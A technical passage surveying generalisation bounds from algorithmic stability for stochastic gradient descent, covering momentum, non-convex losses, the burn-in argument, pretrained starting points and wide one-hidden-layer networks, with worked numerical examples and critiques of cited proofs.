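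For the same a = 2, stopping gradient descent after n steps gives a bound of order n^(−1/2), or 0.0045. The bound based on the margin of the direction that gradient descent approaches in the limit is larger, of order n^(−1/3), or 0.027. Schliserman and Koren conclude that early stopping can improve test performance. However, both figures are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that a longer run would do worse.

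Tails that fall faster than exponentially do not help either. For e^(−m²), the ratio of gradient to loss grows with m, so the stronger self-bounding property fails and the stability bound is slightly worse. Among the losses analysed, the logistic loss, with its exponential tail, best balances quick fitting and stability.

### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, and most practitioners use it in some form. Hardt and colleagues did not analyse it, but they suggested that it might speed up training and harm generalisation, because momentum methods are less robust to noise than plain gradient methods on convex problems.

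*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* examines this possibility for nonnegative, convex and β-smooth losses, without a Lipschitz constant. In the version due to Polyak, the update is

m_t = b·m_{t−1} + g_t,  w_{t+1} = w_t − ηm_t,

where g_t is the gradient on the sampled example and b, often 0.9, is the momentum parameter. Eliminating m_t gives

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t + b(w_t − w_{t−1}).

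The next position depends on the last two, so non-expansive gradient steps no longer guarantee that two runs stay close. If the runs enter a flat region at different speeds, the distance between them keeps growing even though every gradient there is zero.

The proof first writes m_t as a sum of all past gradients, in which g_k has the weight b^(t−k). The squared distance after a step then contains inner products between the current difference w_t − w'_t and differences of old gradients, to which co-coercivity does not apply. The proof therefore traces w_t − w'_t back to the moment when SGD computed each gradient. This pairs every gradient difference with the right positions, at the cost of some extra squared gradient differences. Co-coercivity is strong enough to cancel these on the shared examples if

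η ≤ (1 − b)²/(β(1 + b)(3 − b)).

Only the steps on the replaced example remain, and the self-bounding property converts them into training losses:

ρ² ≤ (2(1 + b)²/(1 − b)³ + T/((1 − b)²n)) · (8eβη²/n) Σ E R_S(w_t).

For b = 0, this is the bound for plain SGD, up to a constant. This bound grows with b, and the corresponding bound on ρ grows by a factor of at most order (1 − b)^(−3/2), which is about 32 for b = 0.9.

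Much of this increase comes from larger steps. A gradient moves the parameters by η at first, then by bη, b²η and so on, for a total of h = η/(1 − b) times its length. If h rather than η stays fixed, the bound depends on b only through

(2(1 + b)²/(1 − b) + T/n)h².

With the same sum of training losses, momentum of 0.9 then raises the bound on ρ by a factor of 2.6 after 10 passes and 1.3 after 100. This is consistent with an older result by Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, who found that on a convex problem with one parameter, the uniform stability of SGD with momentum is at least about 2L²hT/n, the upper bound for plain SGD with step size h.

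For any fixed b, the excess risk has the same order as without momentum, √(R(w*)/n) or 1/n, provided the run has at least about n/(1 − b) steps. Momentum therefore need not harm generalisation by more than a constant factor in this setting. But the analysis does not show that momentum speeds up training. When a perfect model exists, the bound on the training loss is 3D²/(2hT), the same as for plain SGD with step size h. The condition on η is also strict, limiting h to 0.025/β at b = 0.9, compared with 0.33/β without momentum.

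The same results hold, with slightly different constants, for Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction. Chen and colleagues had proved that the full-batch form of this method has uniform stability of order T²/n on quadratic losses, and conjectured that the same bound holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren later refuted the conjecture with a problem on which the instability grows exponentially with T. In their example, b increases towards 1 during training, and the result concerns the worst pair of datasets.

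For SGD with any such schedule, the 2026 paper shows that on-average model stability grows at most polynomially. But the proof bounds only how far the parameters can move from their starting point, and after the first pass, the factor multiplying the training losses no longer shrinks as n grows.

The paper also reports experiments with logistic regression on eight public datasets. The authors changed one training example, trained on both versions and repeated this 100 times for each setting. The distance between the runs increased with b, as the bound predicts. However, they held η at 0.01 while raising b from 0 to 0.99, which made h 100 times larger. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of momentum from that of a larger step. For inputs of length 1, the theorem would allow a step size of only about 0.0001 at b = 0.99.

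## Non-convex losses with smooth gradients

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters, so the previous stability bounds for SGD do not cover it. Convexity guarantees that a small enough step on a shared example never moves two runs further apart. Without it, such a step can increase the distance between the runs, and later steps can increase it further.

Hardt and colleagues nevertheless proved a bound for losses that are β-smooth, L-Lipschitz and always between 0 and 1. If the step sizes never increase and are at most c/t, the uniform stability after T steps is at most

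((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

The exponent of T is below 1, so the bound shrinks as n grows if T grows more slowly than n^(1+1/(βc)). With βc = 1, for example, T can grow almost as fast as n².

### How a shared step separates two runs

Smoothness alone limits the difference between the two gradients to β times the distance. In the worst case, this difference points along the line that joins the runs and pushes them apart, so a step on a shared example gives

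δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + η_t‖∇f(w_t) − ∇f(w'_t)‖ ≤ (1 + η_tβ)δ_t.

The loss −(β/2)w² attains this limit, since each step multiplies w by exactly 1 + ηβ. Its graph peaks at zero, so two runs that start on opposite sides of zero move apart faster and faster.

The replaced example comes up with probability 1/n and adds at most 2η_tL, as before. Hence

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + η_tβ) E δ_t + 2η_tL/n.

With a constant step size, the separations form a geometric series that grows instead of fading:

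E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn)) · ((1 + ηβ)^T − 1).

This bound grows exponentially with T. With β = 10 and η = 0.1, it roughly doubles at every step. For L = 1 and 50,000 examples, it exceeds 1 after 18 steps.

Steps of size c/t turn the exponential into a power. After a separation at step t, the remaining steps can multiply it by at most

∏ (1 + βc/k) ≤ exp(βc Σ 1/k) ≤ (T/t)^(βc),

where k runs from t + 1 to T. The sum of 1/k grows only like a logarithm, which cancels the exponential. Step sizes that shrink more slowly do not achieve this. With steps of 0.1/√t and β = 10, the same product over 500,000 steps is about e^1400.

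### The burn-in argument

Ten passes over n = 50,000 examples give T = 500,000 steps. If L = 1, c = 0.1 and β = 10, then βc = 1 and the product above equals (T + 1)/(t + 1). Summing the separations then gives an expected distance of at most 2cLT/n = 2. Because L = 1, the expected difference in loss is also at most 2, which is a vacuous bound for a loss between 0 and 1.

Half of that total comes from the event that SGD draws the replaced example at its first step. This event has a probability of 1/50,000, but the recursion then allows a final distance of 50,000. The losses of the two models can't differ by more than 1, so the event adds at most 1/50,000 to the expected difference in loss.

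Hardt and colleagues used this limit for all early draws. Choose a step t_0 no later than n. There are two cases:

- SGD draws the replaced example within the first t_0 steps. This has probability at most t_0/n, with or without replacement, and the losses then differ by at most 1.
- SGD does not draw it by then. The runs are still identical at step t_0, and only later steps can separate them.

The initial stretch of identical steps is called the burn-in period. By the time the runs separate, the step size has already shrunk. In the second case, the recursion starts from zero at step t_0 and gives

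E[δ_T | δ_{t_0} = 0] ≤ Σ (2cL/(tn)) · (T/t)^(βc) ≤ (2L/(βn)) · (T/t_0)^(βc),

where t runs from t_0 + 1 to T. Combining the cases bounds the expected difference in loss by

t_0/n + (2L²/(βn)) · (T/t_0)^(βc).

A later t_0 raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice,

t_0 = (2cL² T^(βc))^(1/(βc+1)),

at which the second term equals the first divided by βc. The sum is then the bound of Hardt and colleagues, apart from their n − 1 in place of n.

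In the numerical example, t_0 is 316. SGD has only a 0.6% probability of drawing the replaced example by step 316, but those early draws accounted for 99.7% of the original total of 2. The two terms are now about 0.0063 each, so the bound is 0.013.

The result depends heavily on β:

| β | βc | Best t_0 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 316 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,700 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 5 | 43,000 | 1.0 |
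| 100 | 10 | 131,000 | 2.9 |

The bound is vacuous for β ≥ 50. At β = 100, the t_0 given by the formula falls after the first pass, where the burn-in argument no longer applies.

### How far such a run can move

In every row of the table, the step sizes add up to only about 1.4, so with L = 1 no run can end further than that from its starting point. The first pass accounts for up to 1.14 of this distance and the other nine passes together for 0.23. At a constant step size of 0.1, SGD could cover the same distance in 14 steps. The theorem therefore guarantees a small gap for a run that may not move far enough to fit the data. A smaller c would make the bound small again for a more curved loss, but it would reduce the distance further. At β = 100, keeping βc at 1 requires c = 0.01, and the total distance is then at most 0.14.

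Other stabilisers help less than reducing c. Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay replaces β with β − μ in the growth factor, but μ = 0.01 makes almost no difference when β is 100. Clipping and dropout can break non-expansiveness for convex losses, but they leave the growth factor of 1 + ηβ unchanged for non-convex ones, because neither clipping two gradients to the same maximum length nor deleting the same entries from both can increase the distance between them. Clipping also replaces one of the two factors of L with the maximum length.

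### Why full-batch descent has no burn-in period

Full-batch runs can already be 2η_1L/n apart after the first step, because every update includes the replaced example with weight 1/n. *Black-Box Generalization* (2022) bounds the distance after T steps by

δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ η_t ∏ (1 + ((n − 1)/n)η_kβ),

where k again runs from t + 1 to T. With β = 10 and the other values as before, this is 2, compared with 0.013 for SGD.

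The bound on the average distance between the two trained models is almost the same for SGD and full-batch gradient descent. For SGD, nearly all of it comes from rare runs that draw the differing example early, and because the loss is bounded, those runs can add only a limited amount to the expected difference in loss. Full-batch gradient descent is deterministic, so it has no rare runs to treat separately.

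Mini-batches fall in between. A batch of m examples contains the replaced one with probability m/n, so an early draw becomes m times as likely. With batches of 100 and the same 500,000 steps, the best t_0 falls to 32 and the bound rises to 0.13. A fixed order also loses the burn-in period under uniform stability, because in the worst case the replaced example comes first. On-average stability restores it by averaging over the example's position.

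This does not show that full-batch descent generalises worse. *Select without Fear* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias, 2023) proves an upper bound of order T^(βc)/n on the generalisation gap for every procedure that chooses its batches independently of the data, including full-batch descent. The bound holds for step sizes c/t with βc < 1 and does not require the loss to be bounded.

They also found a lower limit that no choice of batches can avoid if the loss is smooth but need not be Lipschitz. For every such procedure, some problem has a generalisation gap of at least

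((T + 1)^(ln(1+βc)) − 1)/(2n).

For full-batch descent, they quote an upper bound of order T^(βc)√(ln T)/n. The exponents nearly agree when βc is small, so random batches cannot do much better than full batches on this class of losses. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2022) also shows that full-batch descent generalises on smooth non-convex losses without a Lipschitz condition. In the ten-pass example with βc = 1, the lower bound is 0.089. SGD's bound of 0.013 can be smaller because it assumes bounded gradients and losses. Nikolakakis and colleagues leave open the corresponding lower bound for Lipschitz losses.

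### A proposed improvement and a gap in its proof

Zhang and colleagues argued that the bound of Hardt and colleagues grows too fast. They write the step size as a/(βt), so that a = βc. In this notation, the older bound is of order T^(a/(1+a))/n, and theirs is of order

T^a/n^(1+a).

For K passes, the new rate is K^a/n. With K fixed, it falls as 1/n, while the older bound falls only as n^(−1/(1+a)). With a = 1/2, doubling the dataset would halve the new bound but reduce the older one by only 37%. The new rate is smaller whenever T is below n^(1+1/a), which is also when the older rate is below 1.

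Zhang and colleagues refine the burn-in argument. Hardt and colleagues treat every draw of the replaced example before t_0 as a complete loss of stability, while Zhang and colleagues average over the step t at which that example is first drawn, since a later first draw leaves less time for the separation to grow. For shuffled SGD, t is equally likely to be any step of the first pass, and the average involves the sum of t^(−a) from 1 to n. The calculation requires a < 1, because only then is this sum of order n^(1−a).

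They also give a lower bound of T^a/(6n^(1+a)) on uniform stability when a < 0.1 and training makes more than one pass over the data. The loss in this result is a quadratic that curves downwards in the direction of the replaced input. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this loss does not stay between 0 and 1, so the result is not directly comparable with the bound of Hardt and colleagues. When T > n^(1+1/a), the lower bound exceeds the rate of Hardt and colleagues' bound.

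The proof of the upper bound has a gap. When SGD first draws the replaced example at step t, the proof bounds the distance between the two runs by (2L/n)(T/t)^a. But this expression bounds the average distance over pairs of runs that are still identical at step t. A pair that draws the replaced example at that step separates immediately by up to 2η_tL, which for small t is far more than 2L/n.

A one-parameter example shows how the two runs can move apart. Let the shared examples have the loss −w²/2 for w between −1 and 1, extended linearly outside that range, so that L = β = 1. The replaced example has the loss −w in one dataset and w in the other, and both runs start at w = 0. With step size a/t and a = 1/2, if the replaced example is first drawn at step t, the runs move to 1/(2t) and −1/(2t). The shared examples then multiply both positions by about √(T/t) by step T, provided the runs are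 still between −1 and 1.

For T = 500,000, a first draw within about the first 50 steps takes the runs that far. Its probability is about 50/n, so the uniform stability is at least about 100/n. In general, the number of such early steps is of order T^(a/(1+a)), which makes the uniform stability of order

T^(a/(1+a))/n.

This is the rate of Hardt and colleagues. With a fixed number of passes, it shrinks more slowly than K^a/n, so the proposed rate can't hold for all smooth Lipschitz losses. Levelling the hill off further out would keep the loss bounded without changing the order of the rate. The older rate therefore has the right dependence on T and n in the worst case.

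### Constant step sizes

Practitioners often hold the step size constant for long periods. On the same hill with η = 0.1, the first draw of the replaced example puts the runs at 0.1 and −0.1, and 25 steps on shared examples take them past 1 and −1. After one shuffled pass, the runs are more than 2 apart unless the replaced example came up in the last 25 steps. More data does not prevent this, because the replaced example comes up once per pass whatever the value of n.

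Zhang and colleagues proved that the instability can be exponential. For a constant step size proportional to a and more than n steps, they constructed a smooth non-convex loss with a uniform stability of at least

exp(aT/2)/n².

At a = 0.1, the exponent is 2,500 after one pass over 50,000 examples. Unlimited growth requires unbounded gradients, which their quadratic loss has. If the loss is L-Lipschitz, the runs can never be more than 2ηLT apart. But this bound doesn't shrink as n grows either, so it can't show that more data closes the gap.

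No useful general bound for constant step sizes exists under these assumptions alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a theory of deep learning needs different conditions, and they leave open which properties of the data distribution or the loss would give better bounds.

The hill is a special case because both runs start exactly at the top, where the smallest push decides which way they go. If they started well down one slope, both would move the same way, and a valley at the bottom could bring them together again. Worst-case analysis must cover a start at the top even if SGD never starts near such a point.

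### Curvature at the starting point

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced the worst-case curvature in the bound with the curvature at the point where training starts. They bounded on-average stability because a bound on uniform stability would still have to hold for the worst dataset.

Curvature at a point is described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its norm ‖∇²f(w; z)‖ is the largest curvature in any direction, upwards or downwards. Kuzborskij and Lampert assume that the Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. A step on a shared example z then multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + η_tξ_t, where

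ξ_t = ‖∇²f(w_0; z)‖ + (ρ/2)(‖w_t − w_0‖ + ‖w'_t − w_0‖).

The first term is the curvature at the starting point w_0. The second allows for its change as the runs move away.

A low starting loss limits this movement. Apart from noise, each step lowers the population risk by an amount of order η_t‖∇R(w_t)‖², and the total decrease can't exceed R(w_0) − R*, where R* is the lowest possible population risk. If σ² bounds the variance of the gradients across examples, the curvature that matters is, up to logarithmic factors,

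γ = min(β, E‖∇²f(w_0; z)‖ + ρ(cσ + √(c(R(w_0) − R*)))).

For steps of c/t, the resulting bound on on-average stability is

((1 + 1/(cγ))/n) · (2cL²)^(1/(1+cγ)) · (T · E R(A(S)))^(cγ/(1+cγ)).

This bound has the same form as the earlier one, except that γ replaces β and T is multiplied by the trained model's expected test loss. The extra factor comes from the burn-in argument. When the loss is never negative, an early draw can raise the loss on the replaced example by at most the trained model's loss on that example. The average of this loss over datasets is the expected test loss, which may be much smaller than 1.

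One pass over 50,000 examples with L = 1, c = 0.1 and β = 100 illustrates the intended effect. The bound of Hardt and colleagues is 0.36, while the new formula gives 0.0013 if γ is only 10 and the expected test loss is 0.1. However, this value of c exceeds the theorem's limit.

### Pretrained starting points

A model pretrained on a related task often starts with a low loss on the new one. If further training does not raise the population risk on average, the initial risk R(w_0) can replace the final test loss in the bound, which then goes to zero as R(w_0) does. The bound is also smaller when the loss has low curvature at the starting point, so two pretrained models with equal losses may not be equally good places to start.

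Kuzborskij and Lampert turn this into a rule for choosing among pretrained models. One estimates the loss and the norm of the Hessian at each model on the new training data, then starts from the model with the smallest bound. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian gives the norm without storing the whole matrix. Comparing many candidates on the same data weakens the guarantee only through the logarithm of their number.

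For convex losses with steps of c/√t, no Hessian is needed. The bound is then of order

√(c(R(w_0) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n.

The starting loss affects only the first term. If the gradients vary greatly between examples, the second term dominates, and a low starting loss gives no improvement over the earlier bound for convex losses.

Kuzborskij and Lampert tested the non-convex formula on the MNIST handwritten digits with a convolutional network of about 18,000 parameters. Their bound was roughly ten times smaller than Hardt and colleagues' bound. They also computed the bound for seven starting points taken at intervals of 200 training steps, and the pretrained ones gave even smaller bounds. They attributed this to the lower validation error, which they used as an estimate of R(w_0).

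The constants in this experiment are estimates. The value of β, about 1,692, is the largest Hessian norm found along the training path, and the norm could be larger elsewhere. More importantly, the theorem requires c to be no larger than 1/β, or about 0.0006 here, but the experiment used 0.001. The plotted curves therefore show how the two formulas compare, but they are not guaranteed bounds for this network.

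The theorem also covers at most one pass over the data, and a second condition on the step size is much stricter:

c ≤ 1/(4(2β ln T)²).

For β = 10 and one pass over 50,000 examples, c can be at most about 0.000005. With L = 1, the whole pass then moves the parameters by at most 0.00006. Even if the curvature were β at every step, the distance between the runs would grow by a factor of at most T^(βc), or 1.0006. A flatter starting point can therefore reduce this factor by no more than 0.06%. The advice drawn from the theorem, to start in a flat region, matters only for larger steps, which the proof does not cover.

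## Wide networks with one hidden layer and the role of the activation function

Smoothness limits a loss's curvature in both directions, but with small enough steps only downward curvature pushes two runs apart on a shared example. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, the downward curvature is of order 1/√m, so it is close to zero when the layer is wide. SGD can then train for a useful time with constant step sizes, which the general bounds for non-convex losses do not allow. *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (Richards and Rabbat, 2021) brought this idea into stability analysis.

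### The first and second derivatives of the network

For an input x of length at most 1, let the network's output be

Φ(w; x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩),

where the sum runs over the m hidden units. Unit j has its own weight vector w_j, and σ is the activation function. The output weights a_j are +1 or −1 and stay fixed, so training changes only the vectors w_j, which together form w. Suppose that the slope of σ never exceeds G in size and its second derivative never exceeds b.

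The gradient of the output with respect to w_j is

(a_j/√m) σ'(⟨w_j, x⟩) x,

which is no longer than G/√m. The gradients for the m units combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so the full gradient is no longer than G, whatever the width.

Each w_j appears in only one term of the sum, so the mixed second derivatives for two different units are zero. The Hessian of the output therefore consists of m separate blocks, one per unit:

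(a_j/√m) σ''(⟨w_j, x⟩) xxᵀ.

The curvature of such a matrix in any direction is at most that of its most curved block, which is b/√m here. Widening the layer therefore lowers this limit on the curvature without lowering the limit on the gradient.

Now apply the logistic loss ℓ to the margin u = yΦ(w; x). By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss is

ℓ''(u) ∇Φ∇Φᵀ + yℓ'(u) ∇²Φ.

The first term has no negative curvature because ℓ is convex. The slope of ℓ is at most 1 in absolute value, so the second term has curvature at least −b/√m. The loss is therefore L-Lipschitz with L = G, and weakly convex with parameter b/√m. Its smoothness constant β is at most G²/4 + b/√m.

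### Which activations qualify

| Activation | σ(u) | Largest slope G | Largest second derivative b |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−u)) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| tanh | tanh u | 1 | 0.77 |
| softplus | ln(1 + e^u) | 1 | 0.25 |
| GELU | u times the normal distribution function at u | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | max(0, u) | 1 | none (corner at 0) |

ReLU's second derivative is zero except at its corner, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1. Two weight vectors on opposite sides of the corner can be arbitrarily close and still have gradients that differ by 1/√m. If this happens in all m units, the gradients of the output differ by 1 in total. No fixed multiple of the distance between the runs bounds this difference, so the argument fails at any width.

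Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation helps only if the approximation is not too sharp. The function ln(1 + e^(su))/s approaches ReLU as s grows, but its second derivative reaches s/4. The negative curvature is of order b/√m, where b bounds the activation's second derivative and m is the number of hidden units, so increasing s tenfold requires a hundred times as many units for the same guarantee.

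### How width limits the stretching

Between two points w and w', the difference in gradients equals H(w − w'), where H is the average Hessian along the line that joins them. For a weakly convex loss, the eigenvalues of H lie between −b/√m and β. If η ≤ 2/β, a step on a shared example therefore multiplies the distance by at most 1 + ηb/√m. The earlier recursion for non-convex losses then holds with b/√m in place of β, and for SGD with replacement it gives

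E δ_T ≤ (2L√m/(bn)) · (e^(ηTb/√m) − 1).

As m grows, this approaches the convex bound 2LηT/n. The exponential factor is the most by which the remaining steps can stretch an early separation. With ηT = 100, b = L = 1 and 50,000 examples, the width has this effect:

| Hidden units m | Total stretch factor | Bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 0.029 |
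| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0069 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 0.0042 |

For a convex loss, the bound would be 0.0040. An argument that uses only smoothness, with β = 1/4, would give a stretch factor of e^25, or about 70 billion, even for an infinitely wide network.

To keep the stretch factor constant, the width must grow like (ηT)². With a step size of 0.1, ηT = 100 is reached after 1,000 steps, a fiftieth of a pass. A full pass, where ηT = 5,000, would need 25 million units for a factor of 2.7. With η = 1/√n, one pass needs 50,000 units for the same factor.

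Richards and Rabbat studied full-batch gradient descent, which satisfies the same recursion. They also proved a version that limits the negative curvature only at the points the run visits, because measured negative curvature often shrinks during training. This version needs more training examples, and they did not extend it to SGD.

### Squared error without the neural tangent kernel

With squared error, the slope of the loss is the prediction error Φ(w; x) − y, which has no fixed limit. The negative curvature can be as large as

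b|Φ(w; x) − y|/√m,

so the proof must also show that the predictions stay under control during training.

Most earlier proofs for wide networks replaced the network with its tangent at the starting weights w_0,

Φ(w_0; x) + ⟨∇Φ(w_0; x), w − w_0⟩.

The tangent model is linear with fixed features, and the inner products between these features form the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Training it is a convex problem. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed the actual network instead. They cite evidence that the kernel describes only networks much wider than those used in practice.

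They bound the prediction error through the distance the weights travel. For η ≤ 1/β, each full-batch step lowers the training loss by at least (η/2)‖∇R_S‖². The total decrease cannot exceed the starting loss R_S(w_0), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

‖w_T − w_0‖ ≤ √(2ηT R_S(w_0)).

The output changes by at most G per unit of distance the weights move, so the prediction errors grow no faster than √(ηT), and the negative curvature is at most of order √(ηT)/√m. Over the whole run, the exponent of the stretch factor is therefore at most of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m. This stays bounded if m is at least of order (ηT)³, whereas order (ηT)² is enough for the logistic loss.

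At this width, the generalisation gap has a bound of the same form as for convex losses, in which the training loss along the run replaces the Lipschitz constant. A guarantee on the test error needs more units, because negative curvature also slows the fall in training loss. It adds a term of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m to the optimisation error, and keeping this below 1/(ηT) requires a width of order (ηT)⁵. The expected population risk is then at most

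(1 + C(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n)) · E min_w [R_S(w) + C'‖w − w_0‖²/(ηT)],

where C and C' do not depend on n, T or η. The minimum is small if some network near the starting point fits the data well. The bound holds for any starting weights, whereas kernel proofs usually need random ones.

Richards and Kuzborskij use early stopping to handle noisy labels. They train for n^a steps with a constant step size and a width of order n^(5a), where a is between 0 and 1. The population risk then approaches the lowest value the noise allows, provided a network at a fixed distance from the initialisation achieves that value. The excess risk is of order n^(−a) or n^(a−1), whichever is larger. With n = 50,000 examples and a = 1/2, ignoring constants, the excess risk is 0.0045 and the width is 560 billion. At a = 1/5, the width falls to 50,000 but the excess risk rises to 0.11.

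Although the proof does not use the kernel, its width condition keeps the network close to its linear approximation at the starting weights. If the weights move a distance D, the output differs from this approximation by at most bD²/(2√m). For m = (ηT)³ and the longest distance gradient descent can travel, this error is at most bR_S(w_0)/√(ηT), which is 0.03 for ηT = 224, b = 1 and a starting loss of 1/2. Avoiding the kernel therefore removes assumptions about the starting weights and the data, but the proof does not yet cover networks that behave very differently from their linear approximations.

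A convex loss has a monotone gradient, and Richards and Kuzborskij found that the gradient was almost monotone in a simulation with a sigmoid network and ten-dimensional inputs. They used a step size of η = 1 and T = 10,000 steps, for which even the weaker condition, a width of (ηT)³, would require about 10¹² units. Near-convexity can therefore persist well outside the range the theorem covers, at least on a simple problem.

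### Narrower networks and SGD

Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, reduced the required width by using the fact that the two runs train on nearly the same data. The stretch factor depends on the curvature between the runs. Full-batch training never raises the training loss, so the prediction errors at either run are under control on average, and between the runs they can grow only with δ_t. Richards and Kuzborskij had bounded δ_t by the distance each run travels, of order √(ηT). Lei and colleagues showed by induction that it is at most of order (ηT)^(3/2)/n. The width needed for the gap bound falls from (ηT)³ to

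(ηT)² + (ηT)⁵/n².

For ηT = √n and 50,000 examples, that reduces the required width from 11 million units to 50,000, ignoring constants. A sharper estimate of the distance to a good reference network also reduces the width needed for the excess risk bound from (ηT)⁵ to (ηT)³.

SGD needs a separate argument because a step on one example can raise the loss on the others, and a low average loss does not limit the error on a single example. Lei and colleagues proved by induction that the SGD weights stay within order √(ηT) of the start if m is at least of order (ηT)³. The mean squared distance between the runs is then at most

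ρ² ≤ (8e²β/n)(1 + T/n) η² Σ E R_S(w_t).

This is e times Lei and Ying's bound for smooth convex losses, so at this width non-convexity increases the bound on the squared distance by a factor of only about 2.7.

If the best network lies at a fixed distance from the starting point, about n SGD steps with η of order 1/√n give an excess risk of order 1/√n, provided the width is of order n^(3/2). If that network also fits perfectly, a constant step size improves the rate to 1/n, but ηT is then of order n and the width must be of order n³. Full-batch descent achieves the same rates at the same widths but needs more gradient computations. Rates are slower for targets that are harder to approximate near the starting point.

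Both results require early stopping because the width they require depends on ηT. Ignoring constants, a network with 10,000 units satisfies (ηT)³ ≤ m for ηT up to about 22, or about 220 steps at η = 0.1. Lei and colleagues leave open whether the required width can be independent of T.

### Logarithmic width on separable data

The logistic loss allows a much smaller width because its slope is never larger than the loss itself. The negative curvature of the training loss is therefore at most

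bR_S(w)/√m,

which shrinks as the network fits the data. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, used this property for full-batch gradient descent. They require only that the first and second derivatives of σ have limits, so their theorem covers softplus and GELU. The two squared-error results also require σ itself to be bounded, as tanh and sigmoid are.

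The proof must limit the loss between the two runs as well as at their positions. Suppose the training loss on the line between w and w' is highest at an interior point v. The slope along the line is zero there, and the negative curvature is at most bR_S(v)/√m everywhere on the line. Taylor's theorem then shows that the loss at either end is at least

R_S(v)(1 − b‖w − w'‖²/(2√m)).

So if √m ≥ b‖w − w'‖², the loss at any point between w and w' is at most twice the larger of the losses at w and w'.

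The exponent of the total stretch factor is therefore at most about 2ηb Σ R_S(w_t)/√m, with the sum of the losses replacing the number of steps. If the training loss falls as 1/t over 50,000 steps, the sum is about 11. With η = b = 1 and 10,000 units, the stretch factor is at most about 1.26. Using only the largest slope of the loss would give a bound of e^500.

For the losses to fall this fast, the data must be separable in a suitable sense. Taheri and Thrampoulidis assume that some unit vector u satisfies

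y⟨∇Φ(w_0; x), u⟩ ≥ γ

for every example, so a linear classifier can separate the classes when it uses the network's starting gradients as features. The sum of the training losses is then of order ln²T/(ηγ²), as for linear classifiers on separable data. Keeping the stretch factor bounded requires a width of order ln⁴T/γ⁴. After about n steps, the expected test loss is of order 1/n up to logarithms.

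The constants are large. If the starting outputs never exceed 1 in size and γ = 1/2, the theorem for softplus requires about 110 million units for 50,000 steps. With 50,000 examples, it bounds the generalisation gap by 0.32. Increasing the numbers of steps and examples a thousandfold raises the width requirement only about sixfold, whereas a requirement of n³ would grow a billionfold.

The margin can also depend strongly on the data. In the noisy XOR problem, two of the d input coordinates determine the label and the others are random signs. No linear classifier on the original inputs can solve it. Taheri and Thrampoulidis show that a network with softplus units has a margin of order 1/d, which leads to a test loss of order d³/n with n examples and a width of order d⁶, up to logarithms. For d = 20 and n = 50,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the test loss is 0.16 and the width is 64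 million units. The full bounds are far larger because the margin they prove for softplus is 0.1/(80d), or 1/16,000 here.

Ji and Telgarsky had shown in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (2019) that a width polynomial in ln n is enough on separable data. Their class-wide bound gave a rate of order 1/√n but also covered ReLU. The stability argument improves the rate for smooth activations and reduces the required width's dependence on the margin γ from γ^(−8) to γ^(−4).

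The following table compares the three results for networks with smooth activations. The last column leaves out all constants and the dependence on the margin.

| Result | Loss and training | Rate | Width | Units for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | squared error, full batch | 1/√n | n^(5/2) | 560 billion |
| Lei and colleagues | squared error, full batch or SGD | 1/√n | n^(3/2) | 11 million |
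| Lei and colleagues, perfect model | squared error, full batch or SGD | 1/n | n³ | 125 trillion |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | logistic loss on separable data, full batch | 1/n, up to logarithms | ln⁴n | 14,000 |

These widths are sufficient for the proofs, and none of the three papers shows that narrower networks generalise worse. Taheri and Thrampoulidis leave the extension to SGD open.

### Training the output weights

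All three results fix the output weights, whereas ordinary training changes both layers. If a_j can change, the loss gains mixed derivatives between a_j and w_j, which contain σ' instead of σ''. For the logistic loss, Richards and Rabbat limit the negative curvature with both layers trained to

(b max|a_j| + 2G)/√m.

The order in m stays the same. For tanh with output weights of at most 1, the constant rises from 0.77 to 2.77, so the same stretch factor requires about 13 times as many units. This limit holds only while the output weights stay bounded, and they can grow.

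Excess risk is harder to bound. Richards and Rabbat's basic bound contains the product of the negative curvature and the squared length of the best weights. If that length includes the weights of both layers, this product can vanish only if the network's output becomes nearly constant. Richards and Rabbat avoid this problem by using a more refined condition on curvature.

### Other scalings

Some theories replace the factor 1/√m with the more general 1/m^c, where c is between 1/2 and 1, and c = 1 is the mean-field scaling. *Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) extends the squared-error analysis to this whole range. For c = 1, its bound on the generalisation gap requires a width of only order ηT.

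Much of this saving comes from slower training. At c = 1, the gradient of the output is √m times smaller than at the usual scaling, so a step with the same step size η changes the predictions m times less. If ηT = m, the bound on the total change in the predictions during training is the same as for ηT = 1 at the usual scaling.

The excess-risk result also restricts which functions the network can learn. At c = 1, Wang and colleagues need the best weights to have a length below order m^(1/3). The output of such a network can vary by at most order m^(−1/6), so it approaches a constant as the width m grows. Richards and Rabbat had pointed out that assumptions of this kind can force wide networks to make nearly constant predictions.

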